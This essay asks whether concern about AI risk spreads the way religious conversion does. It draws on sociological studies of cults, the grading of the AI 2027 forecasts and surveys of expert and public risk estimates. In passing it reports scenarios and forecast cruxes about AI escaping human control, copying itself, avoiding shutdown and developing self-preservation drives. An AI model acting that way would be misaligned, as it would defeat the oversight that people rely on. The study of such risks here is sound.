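In the early 1960s two graduate students in California, John Lofland and Rodney Stark, watched people join a small religious group that expected God to restore the world to the condition of Eden by 1967. The group was the first American branch of what became the Unification Church, whose members are often called Moonies. Its missionary, a former professor from Korea, gave public talks when she arrived, but they won no converts, according to *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (Everton, 2013). Most later research on conversion builds on Lofland and Stark's study or disputes it. The study is a natural model to try on concern about AI because it follows people who came to believe that the world was about to change completely.

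Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, list seven conditions for becoming an active member. Each one narrows the pool of possible converts:

1. The person has felt acute strain for a long time.
2. They interpret their problems in religious terms, not psychiatric or political ones.
3. Conventional churches haven't helped, so they have come to think of themselves as a religious seeker.
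4. They meet the group at a turning point, such as a move, a lost job or the end of a degree.
5. They form a close bond with at least one member, or already have one.
6. They have few close ties outside the group, or those ties don't pull against it.
7. They spend time with committed members every day.

The first six were enough to make people sincerely say they believed, and the seventh led them to give the group their wages and spare time as well.

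One early convert, Lester, felt destined to revive the church single-handed. He had quit a seminary and was losing interest in his graduate studies. He knew many people in religious circles, but none of them well, and he got on badly with his parents. Then he became strongly attached to the missionary. For weeks after he turned his life over to her, he still told an observer that he had not entirely reconciled her doctrine with his intellect.

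The study's best-known finding is that attachment generally came before agreement. Lofland and Stark wrote that final conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Someone could also leave the group before losing the belief. A newly married student began to believe as he grew close to Lester and the missionary, but his wife could not accept the group. He left in tears, still thinking the message was probably true, and took months to lose the belief completely.

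Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of the 21 converts, and all 15 fitted the model. But they built the model from the same people, which makes the fit less impressive. "Acute strain" was also a broad category that included unhappy marriages, a fear of talking to people and a wish to be famous.

### What survived later tests

David Snow spent a year and a half taking part in Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members chant for happiness and world peace. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) combines his observations with testimonies from the movement's newspaper. Of the 330 testimonies with enough detail, 82 per cent described recruitment through friends or relatives. Only 22 per cent of these converts had been religious seekers or had looked to religion to solve their problems.

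Many converts said they had had serious problems before they joined, but some had noticed these problems only afterwards. One said he had thought he was "a saint before I chanted" and then discovered what a rotten person he had been. Snow and Phillips suggest that converts learn to see their earlier lives as troubled, so asking them afterwards can't show that trouble led them to convert.

In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (1984), Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies, including the original one. They found that close bonds with members mattered in eight. They say intensive contact mattered in all ten, though their table lists no evidence on it for the Mormons. Seeking, and a lack of close ties elsewhere, mattered mainly in groups that had a bad reputation and asked recruits to give up their former lives. Lofland at first called the model universal but, according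 to Breschel, later described it as an example of how to build a model for one particular movement.

No published study seems to have applied this model, or any other model of religious conversion, to beliefs about AI catastrophe. Applied loosely, the model would fit an anxious computer science graduate who moves to San Francisco, makes friends at an AI safety meeting and takes a job with one of them. Most of its conditions would also fit an anxious graduate who moves there and joins a climbing club, so a loose fit is weak evidence that concern about AI wins converts the way religions do. Close bonds and intensive contact were the conditions that held up best in the later tests, so a serious comparison would have to find out whether people concerned about AI had these before they acquired the belief.

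Many prominent AI safety researchers say that Yudkowsky's writings drew them in. If so, the arguments came before the friendships. But Stark, in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, recalls that the Unification Church converts also stressed doctrine once they had learned it, although he and Lofland had seen the friendships come first. A researcher who remembers being convinced by an essay may be making the same mistake, and so may a former member who now remembers simply going along with friends.

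Greil and Rudy are more willing to trust converts about events than about motives or feelings. Meeting someone worried about AI is an event, so people should be less likely to misremember whether it happened before they became worried themselves. According to Everton, Stark said that the Unification Church group "had never succeeded in attracting a stranger" when he and Lofland began watching it. If many people became worried about AI while reading alone, in places with no group to join, the concern would be spreading in a way that the early Unification Church did not.

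### Meeting missionaries at a friend's house

Stark and another sociologist, William Bainbridge, obtained records of Mormon missionary work in Washington state for 1976 and 1977. Everton reports their finding that about one contact in a thousand led to a conversion when missionaries went door to door. The rate was 7 or 8 per cent when a member had referred them to someone, and close to 50 per cent when they met someone at the home of that person's Mormon friend or relative.

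People who agree to meet missionaries at a friend's house have usually become interested already, whereas people who answer the door may have had no prior interest. The 500-fold difference therefore combines the friend's influence with a selection effect.

The church itself seems to have thought friendship was important for winning converts. Stark and Bainbridge found an article in its official magazine telling members to build close ties with outsiders and to play down religion while doing so. The LDS Church's *What Are Nonmembers Interested In?* (1977) reports that 79 per cent of the converts it studied had a Mormon friend, neighbour or colleague whom they respected before they converted. We can't tell whether these ties made conversion more likely without the same figure for people who never converted, which would presumably be very high in Salt Lake City.

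*Social Networks and Conversion*, a chapter that examines data on several new religions, finds that friends are not always the main first point of contact, and that the pattern can change as a movement develops. One of Greil and Rudy's ten studies, of Mormon converts, found that close bonds were not important, though Greil and Rudy doubt that the people in it had really changed their beliefs.

Recruiting through friends can produce very large movements without sudden mass persuasion. Stark calculates that Christianity could have grown from about 1,000 people in the year 40 to 6 million in the year 300 by adding 40 per cent each decade. Rapid growth in the AI safety community would therefore not show either that strong new evidence had convinced people or that they had panicked.

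### What members give up

The economist Laurence Iannaccone offered an explanation for why strict churches are often strong. A service is better when the church is full and everyone sings, but people can enjoy it without contributing much. If enough members do this, the service gets worse for everyone. Rules against drinking or demands on members' time drive away the half-hearted, so the remaining members get more from one another.

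Stark's *The Basis of Mormon Success* supports this with survey data on 430 American Mormons. Among those who attended church every week, 91 per cent identified strongly with their faith, compared with 25 per cent of those who attended less often. If both groups attended every week, the figure for the whole congregation would be 62 per cent. This shows how much half-hearted members could lower a congregation's overall commitment, but not that strict rules keep them away. Weekly attenders would probably be more committed than other members in a lax church too.

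Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler compared 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. Religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more sacrifices, but secular communes did not. So even if the AI safety community demanded sacrifices, those sacrifices might not hold it together the way they do a church.

Concern about AI requires few sacrifices. Anyone can read LessWrong or go to a meeting without changing how they eat, drink or dress. Some effective altruists pledge a tenth of their income to charity, which resembles a tithe, but people can worry about AI without making the pledge, and many who make it give to global health instead.

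The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has a different explanation for how sacrifice might spread a belief. People can lie about what they believe, so learners look for actions that would be foolish if the speaker were lying. Someone who says a mushroom is safe is more convincing after eating it. Henrich calls such actions credibility-enhancing displays, and suggests that martyrdom and fasting help religions spread partly for this reason.

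Some people concerned about AI have made displays of this kind. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal might persuade people whether or not he is right about AI. It also provides some information, because he had seen OpenAI from the inside, unlike a missionary going door to door. On Henrich's theory, company heads who warn of extinction while building more powerful systems should be less convincing, since their actions don't match their words.

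### Who leaves, and what it costs them

Stark and Bainbridge also studied a group that was certain the world would soon end. Everton's *Networks and Religion* quotes their finding that 14 per cent of the leaders' direct relatives left early, compared with 25 per cent of members related only to the leaders' relatives and two-thirds of those with no family in the group. They had all heard the same prophecy and seen the same lack of catastrophe, so differences in evidence are unlikely to explain why some stayed. The leaders' relatives may have believed more strongly to begin with, but leaving the faith also meant leaving their families.

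Researchers could look for the same pattern in AI safety after a disappointing year for AI. If people with few friends in the field lost their concern while equally well-informed people with many friends there kept theirs, the friendships would probably be part of the reason.

Some religions deliberately make it hard to leave. Jehovah's Witnesses are expected to shun people whom their congregation has expelled. The AI safety community has no comparable rule, and friendships in it survive serious disagreement. Ozy Brennan told Religion News Service about regularly attending parties where half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct. Brennan has friends at Anthropic and also knows people who regard the company as part of the problem. These guests disagree about what to do, though, and someone who thinks the whole danger is imaginary might be less welcome, but nobody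 has measured this.

### When the prophecy failed

Critics often expect believers to become more fervent when a prediction fails. This expectation comes largely from one study. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that a great flood would come on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter sent observers to join the group under false pretences.

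In the psychologists' theory of cognitive dissonance, believers who can't bear to have been wrong may seek converts if they have companions to support them, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that this happened after the saucer failed to come. Before dawn, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and members who had avoided reporters began to telephone them.

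Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) draws on newly unsealed papers from the study. According to Kelly, the group had been seeking converts well before the flood was due, and after it failed to come, Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped. He also says that the researchers interfered by fabricating psychic messages, and that Riecken, who posed as a spiritual authority, later admitted he had "precipitated" the climax. If Kelly is right, *When Prophecy Fails* is poor evidence for what believers do when left alone.

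Martin took the name Sister Thedra and spent later decades passing on messages from beings in space. She could apparently give up one prophecy without losing faith in its source.

Before Kelly's article, Stark had already argued that a careful reading of the book shows no general increase in recruitment, and that later studies had not found one either. He thought failed prophecies usually harm a religious movement, as when commitment among Jehovah's Witnesses suffered after the world did not end in 1975. But a movement can recover. Two decades later, Stark and Iannaccone (1997), in *Why the Jehovah's Witnesses Grow so Rapidly*, called the Witnesses the fastest-growing religious movement in the Western world. The Unification Church also survived the failure of its prophecy for 1967.

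Stark concludes that new religions do better when nobody can test their doctrines. By that standard, the AI safety community takes an unnecessary risk when its members publish dated forecasts, because these can be proved wrong. Its central claim, that a sufficiently capable AI would escape human control, is harder to disprove because there is no date by which it must come true.

### How AI 2027 has fared

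The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes how AI might automate AI research and then either take over or remain under human control. Because it contains numbers and dates, critics have an unusually good chance to see how people concerned about AI respond when events depart from the predicted timeline.

In early 2026 the group graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures it could quantify had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would solve 85 per cent of the programming problems in a test called SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score that summer was about 75 per cent. The group judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on track, though these are easier to grade generously, especially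 for the people who made them.

If everything continued at 65 per cent of the predicted speed, events that the scenario placed at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen about 49 months after publication, around May 2029.

The group has also moved its dates both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and by the end of 2025 it was around 2030. In April 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier by more than a year.

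An honest forecast usually moves later while nothing happens, so a later date alone is not a reason to suspect that a forecaster is acting like a prophet who picks a new date when the old one fails. Suppose someone expects an event between 2027 and 2031, with a 20 per cent chance of it happening in each year. Their average date is the middle of 2029. If 2027 passes without the event, only the later years remain, and the average moves to the end of 2029. After another uneventful year it moves to the middle of 2030, so the forecaster has changed the date twice without making a mistake.

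A forecaster can honestly keep saying that an event is about ten years away. If they think it has a 7 per cent chance of happening each year, however long they have already waited, then the chance of it happening within the next ten years is always about even. But on that estimate, there is only an 11 per cent chance that 30 years will pass without the event. If that happened, they should start to suspect that 7 per cent was too high.

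Apart from the drift that comes from time passing without the event, other people shouldn't be able to predict which way a good forecaster will revise a date. If everyone can see that next year's date will be later, the forecaster could have moved it already. The AI Futures Project does reasonably well on this test, since its revisions have moved the date both earlier and later, but a handful of revisions in about a year is a very short record.

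It also matters whether a revision leaves the claim easier or harder to check. William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return by March 1844. When that prediction failed, many of his followers settled on 22 October. When that failed too, some decided that the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody on earth could check it. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has so far published its misses and given new dates for things that people could observe. It would look much more like Miller's followers if 2030 passed and the group announced that AI had taken over in a way nobody could observe.

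So far, *AI 2027* looks more like a forecast that gets corrected than like a prophecy. But this is evidence about only one group, which chose to make predictions it could grade. Others in the AI safety community have made vaguer forecasts or none, and nobody has collected their failed predictions.

### Friends in politics and physics

Comparisons between AI safety and religion usually leave out other things that spread through friends, such as political activism. In 1964 nearly a thousand students were accepted for Freedom Summer, a campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. About a quarter withdrew before it began. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared them with the students who went and found that both groups strongly supported the cause, but those who went were more likely to have friends who were going or already active in civil rights.

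Friends therefore helped explain which of the people who already believed went on to act. In AI safety, too, friends might explain why one worried programmer changes career and another keeps her old job, but not why either is worried. Critics who see that everyone in an AI safety office knows everyone else are looking only at people who have acted.

In 1980 Snow and two other colleagues compiled studies of how various movements recruited members. Everton reports that all but one of the movements found more than half their members through friends and family. The exception was the Hare Krishnas, who required recruits to cut their outside ties, so members had few outside friends left to recruit. The list also included the March of Dimes, an American charity that raised money to fight polio. Its volunteers often joined because they knew someone involved, but polio really was paralysing children,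 and the charity went on to fund the first successful vaccine.

Scientific techniques also spread through personal contact. In 1948 the physicist Richard Feynman introduced simple drawings that help physicists keep track of long calculations about particles. Many colleagues found them baffling. The historian David Kaiser found that nearly all the early users had learned the diagrams from someone who already used them, often at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Freeman Dyson taught them to younger physicists. Soviet physicists, who had little contact with this circle, took them up later. The diagrams gave the right answers even though they spread this way.

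Suppose that 80 per cent of religions and 80 per cent of political movements recruit mainly through friends. Knowing that a new group also does so would not help us judge whether it is more like a religion or a political movement. For a useful comparison, we need features that are common in religions and rare elsewhere.

### The comparison, feature by feature

The table compares the AI safety community with religious groups such as those described above and gives the nearest secular parallel where there is one.

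| Feature | In religious groups | In the AI safety community | Result | Outside religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties before belief | Common, but not universal | Many say they read the arguments first, and nobody has checked the order | Unknown | Common in political movements |
| Duty to recruit | The main task of active Unification Church members | Some members argue that recruiting does more good than research | Match | Common in political campaigns |
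| Intensive contact | Communal houses and daily meetings | Shared offices, homes and friendships, mainly in the Bay Area | Match for the core, unknown for others | Common in armies and start-ups |
| Costly commitment | Strict rules, tithes and time | Some people make large sacrifices, but joining requires none | Match for displays, mismatch for rules | Activists risk arrest |
| Sanctions on doubt and exit | Some groups shun former members | No formal shunning, and the informal cost is unmeasured | Mismatch for formal sanctions, otherwise unknown | Parties expel dissenters |
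| Promised reward | Often reserved for believers | Survival, and for some members immortality, shared with everyone | Mismatch | Most campaigns seek shared benefits |
| Reaction to failed predictions | Usually some loss of members, sometimes a new date or meaning | One group published its misses and moved its dates both ways | Mismatch for that group, unknown for others | Weather forecasters grade themselves |

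Reports about the community document its similarities to religious recruitment fairly well, but all of these similarities have close parallels outside religion. Stronger signs of religious conversion would be that belief follows friendship or that doubters lose their friends, but these claims are still mostly assertions. On present evidence, AI safety recruitment looks more like that of a political movement than that of a church.

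The promised reward is perhaps the clearest difference between religious conversion and concern about AI. The Unification Church group told converts that they would be almost gods for all eternity, and that those who joined before the truth became obvious would hold the best positions. These promises gave outsiders a strong reason to convert quickly, whatever they thought of the evidence.

Someone who becomes concerned about AI gets no such advantage. If concerned people prevent a catastrophe, skeptics like Andreessen will benefit too, and if they fail, believing in the danger won't save them. The well-known exception is Roko's Basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it, but very few people seem to have become concerned because of it. Concerned people can still gain friends, salaries and a sense of importance now, but someone who wanted only the promised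 future could leave the work to others and still enjoy that future.

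## What changes people's estimates of the risk?

Researchers have measured people's opinions before and after an evening lecture, a few headlines, a five-minute reading and eight weeks of argument with the other side, though nobody has followed a large group of people into the AI safety community and recorded their beliefs over time. Some participants in these studies had no friends in the community, so the studies come closer than interviews with members to testing the effect of the arguments alone.

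### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, one of its two authors, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed people anonymously before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

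Participants chose one of seven bands to estimate how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer twice. The median rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, but a median can jump a whole band when a few people near the middle move. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, counting each estimate as the midpoint of its band.

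The size of the change depended on how much people said they already knew about the arguments. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about them.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
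| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Nine of the 15 relative newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered theirs. If those nine had each been equally likely to go either way, all of them would have gone up only once in 512 times. The experts' result is much weaker evidence because only two of them changed their estimates, and both would have moved in the direction they did a quarter of the time by chance. The experts were also self-described.

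The newcomers had no tie to Soares and answered anonymously, so they had little reason to pretend. Their change of mind fits persuasion by argument. But people who have heard few objections are also the least able to resist a confident speaker, so deference would produce the same pattern. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give higher numbers when they answered the same questions again after a talk arguing for one side.

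Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as a second audience that spent an hour with an equally fluent sceptic. If newcomers in that audience lowered their estimates by 12 points, that would suggest newcomers mostly follow whoever is on stage. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might feel that they hadn't known much before. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk on people who had chosen to come. Even before he spoke, their median estimate was about ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023.

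Sceptics did speak at an earlier event, a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. About two thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post by someone who worries about AI and admits that emotion may cloud the analysis, criticises Mitchell for relying on rules of thumb, such as that people in the 1960s also thought intelligent machines were close. Even if that criticism is fair, the audience didn't become more worried after hearing both sides.

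### Headlines and short readings

Headlines provide less argument than a lecture, and less exposure to a speaker's manner and other listeners. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

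One randomly assigned group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing quality would be similar across topics.

The catastrophe headlines raised how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that increase was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for the number of tests. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

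Five headlines contain very little argument, so a quarter of a point is roughly the effect of seeing the claim alone. In the first experiment, the same headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harms by 0.18 points. That looks more like general wariness than a response to anything specific, although this second effect was weaker in the third experiment. People answered the questions straight after reading the headlines, and the effect may have faded by the following week.

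*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, and threats to jobs and children were the most effective. The telephone experiments showed that frightening stories survive retelling well, but extinction by AI may be too remote, or too unpleasant to think about, to gain much from being frightening. However, the test concerned what might move people to act, and people can believe in a danger without acting on it.

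Field asked his AI experts to rate nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts, and rate the statements again. On average they became very slightly more worried, but he couldn't distinguish the change from chance. They found an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, the most convincing of the four, but even that didn't clearly change their views. Among those who gave reasons, one complained that a text extrapolated from a trend in computing power to human-level intelligence, as Kurzweil's books do.

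Experts who barely change their estimates while newcomers change theirs a lot may be weighing the evidence correctly. Someone who has read two articles should change their opinion more after reading another than someone who has read two hundred. But stubborn experts would also barely change their estimates, and Field suggests that people may be defensive as well as finding it hard to update.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

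Field also asked his 111 participants how well they knew various ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's reason for expecting an AI to resist being switched off. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

Their ratings of the nine statements fell into two clusters. People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

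Those who knew the safety literature leaned towards the second view. Field's list of ideas included "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Other links were weaker. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

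These correlations can't show whether knowledge led to concern or concern led people to read, but Field's reading experiment offers some evidence. If experts were sceptical only because they hadn't seen the arguments, reading one should have changed their views, but it barely did. However, five minutes' reading is a poor substitute for months of study, and the texts may not have covered what each person didn't know.

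The Harvard survey points in the opposite direction from Field's. Before the event, people who knew a great deal about the arguments gave about the same estimates as people who knew little. Afterward, the better informed tended to give lower estimates than the others. The way participants were selected could have skewed both surveys. If newcomers attended the Harvard event because they were worried and experts attended out of professional interest, the comparison would hide any tendency of knowledge to increase concern. Most of Field's safety researchers came from one fellowship, which would exaggerate that tendency.

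People can also have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of Field's participants (51 per cent) expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, far more than knew the term for the argument that predicts this. And 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43 per cent thought people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They presumably think the danger is real but smaller than the best-known people warning about it claim, a position that gets little attention when people sort one another into doomers and sceptics.

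### Eight weeks with the other side

Ignorance probably doesn't explain the doubts of sceptics who have studied the subject for weeks. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were not, and had them argue for eight weeks in what researchers call an adversarial collaboration. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project.

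The sceptical and concerned participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions that might settle their disagreement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 per cent. By the end, the median was 0.12 per cent among sceptics and 20 per cent among concerned participants.

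Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group moved substantially towards the other. The concerned group's estimate fell by five points, but not all of that was due to the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. For these three, the spread of concern was a reason to worry less, since a society that notices a danger is more likely to deal with it.

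To close the remaining gap, from 0.12 per cent to 20 per cent, a sceptic's odds would have to grow about 208-fold. That would take nearly eight independent pieces of evidence, each strong enough to double the odds. The sceptics actually moved from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, much less than one doubling.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was apparently not the reason. The choice of participants may have contributed, because the organisers looked for people who disagreed strongly, and people with extreme views may hold them unusually firmly. Still, if the sceptics' estimates were low because they hadn't thought very hard about AI, 80 hours of work should have exposed some gaps in their reasoning and raised their estimates by at least a few percentage points.

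Scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations seldom abandon their positions, whatever the subject. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars from 13 projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some thought they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. So if two camps barely move in eight weeks, that isn't clear evidence of anything peculiar to AI.

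The institute's definition of catastrophe also makes the groups look further apart than they were. It covers extinction and any collapse that leaves fewer than a million people alive, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. It excludes a future in which AI permanently takes control of a large and miserable human population. One reader of the results thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and so found the focus on extinction misleading.

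When the institute asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including ones that would halve the population or make most people's lives very unhappy, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Some of the sceptics were only mildly sceptical by the standards of the public debate. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of mass death was 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

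### What the two groups expected to see

The institute asked participants to look for "cruxes", meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds as much as possible. In its example of a fairly good crux, a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the chance of some warning sign appearing by 2030 at 20 per cent. If the sign appears, she will raise her estimate to 3.37 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41 per cent. The two possible estimates average 1 per cent when weighted by their chances (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41), so she has no reason to change her mind until she sees what happens.

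One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR, or a similar group of testers, would conclude that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly a twentieth. AI's near-term effects on the economy and its progress in many abilities mattered even less.

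In 2023, both groups expected to disagree in 2030 almost as much as they already did. Their different timelines are a simpler explanation for this than group loyalty. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. Events before 2030 are unlikely to make much difference to someone who expects that change in four centuries.

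The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned people started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived. Concerned people also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future, but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

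Another crux for both groups, and one of the most informative, was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mostly because people would infer that their peers had seen surprising new evidence, and less because they want to fit in. That is a sensible way to use other people's judgement, but it could also stop a whole group from changing its mind. If ten people each wait for the others to change their minds before treating a piece of evidence as important, nobody will, however good the evidence is. But if two or three did, the rest could follow.

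### Where the arguments part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied disagreement by using language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show popular with technologists. The models broke each argument into premises, including unstated ones, and labelled each premise as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

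The podcast contained 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 87 optimistic ones. The researchers compared nearly every pessimistic conclusion with every optimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and used the models to look for the underlying points on which the two arguments conflicted. Causal claims made up 40 per cent of these points and forecasts 26 per cent, compared with the 29 and 11 per cent expected if disagreements had followed the mix of premises people used. Present facts made up 19 per cent instead of the expected 39, and values 11 instead of 17.

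LeCun's dispute with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent machine for ever, is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so people can build defences along the way, as they did against spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves, and points out that nobody gets a second chance after an existential mistake. According to the analysis, four of their other disagreements would disappear if they agreed on whether progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up.

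The podcast data also complicate the sceptics' objection to arguments with many steps. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47, so optimism apparently requires almost as much argument as pessimism. LeCun's optimism, for instance, depends partly on the prediction that people will have personal AI assistants at least as clever as any system trying to manipulate them.

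Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, so the models seem to have extracted them fairly accurately. But the guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of everyone who has an opinion. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people hold their views. Someone who believes in or dismisses AI catastrophe because all their friends do will still offer causes and forecasts when an interviewer asks.

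The analysis does establish that evidence could in principle settle most of the stated dispute. By contrast, much of the disagreement over whether chatbots can be real companions seemed to be about what a good relationship is, though that part of the data is small. Koçak and colleagues worry that the argument over existential risk could also become hard to settle with evidence if disputes about how AI works turn into disputes about identity.

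### Who forecast AI better?

If people concerned about AI have noticed something that sceptics have missed, they might also be better at predicting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has some evidence on this from an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in various fields made predictions and tried to persuade one another. The AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. There too, long debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

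The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports how forecasters did on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four questions concerned how soon AI would reach certain scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, or win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, specialists had given the actual outcomes a 24.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For the gold-level Olympiad performance, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent.

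AI had therefore surprised everyone, but the less worried group more. This is probably the best evidence so far that the higher estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe reflected something real about AI. But the evidence comes from only four questions, none of which is about whether people can control AI.

The climate questions suggest another explanation for the specialists' lead. Perhaps specialists simply expect their own field to advance quickly, which would make their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on green technology. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and the specialists' estimate was further off.

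The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, or another that recent trends would continue. People who forecast the near future well didn't give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk than people who forecast it badly. The groups' records therefore can't show which side is right until at least 2030, when more of the questions resolve.

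### Events, coverage or contact?

Surveys repeated over several years can show when concern rose, and so what might have caused it. AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences the same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly in the long run, for example by causing human extinction.

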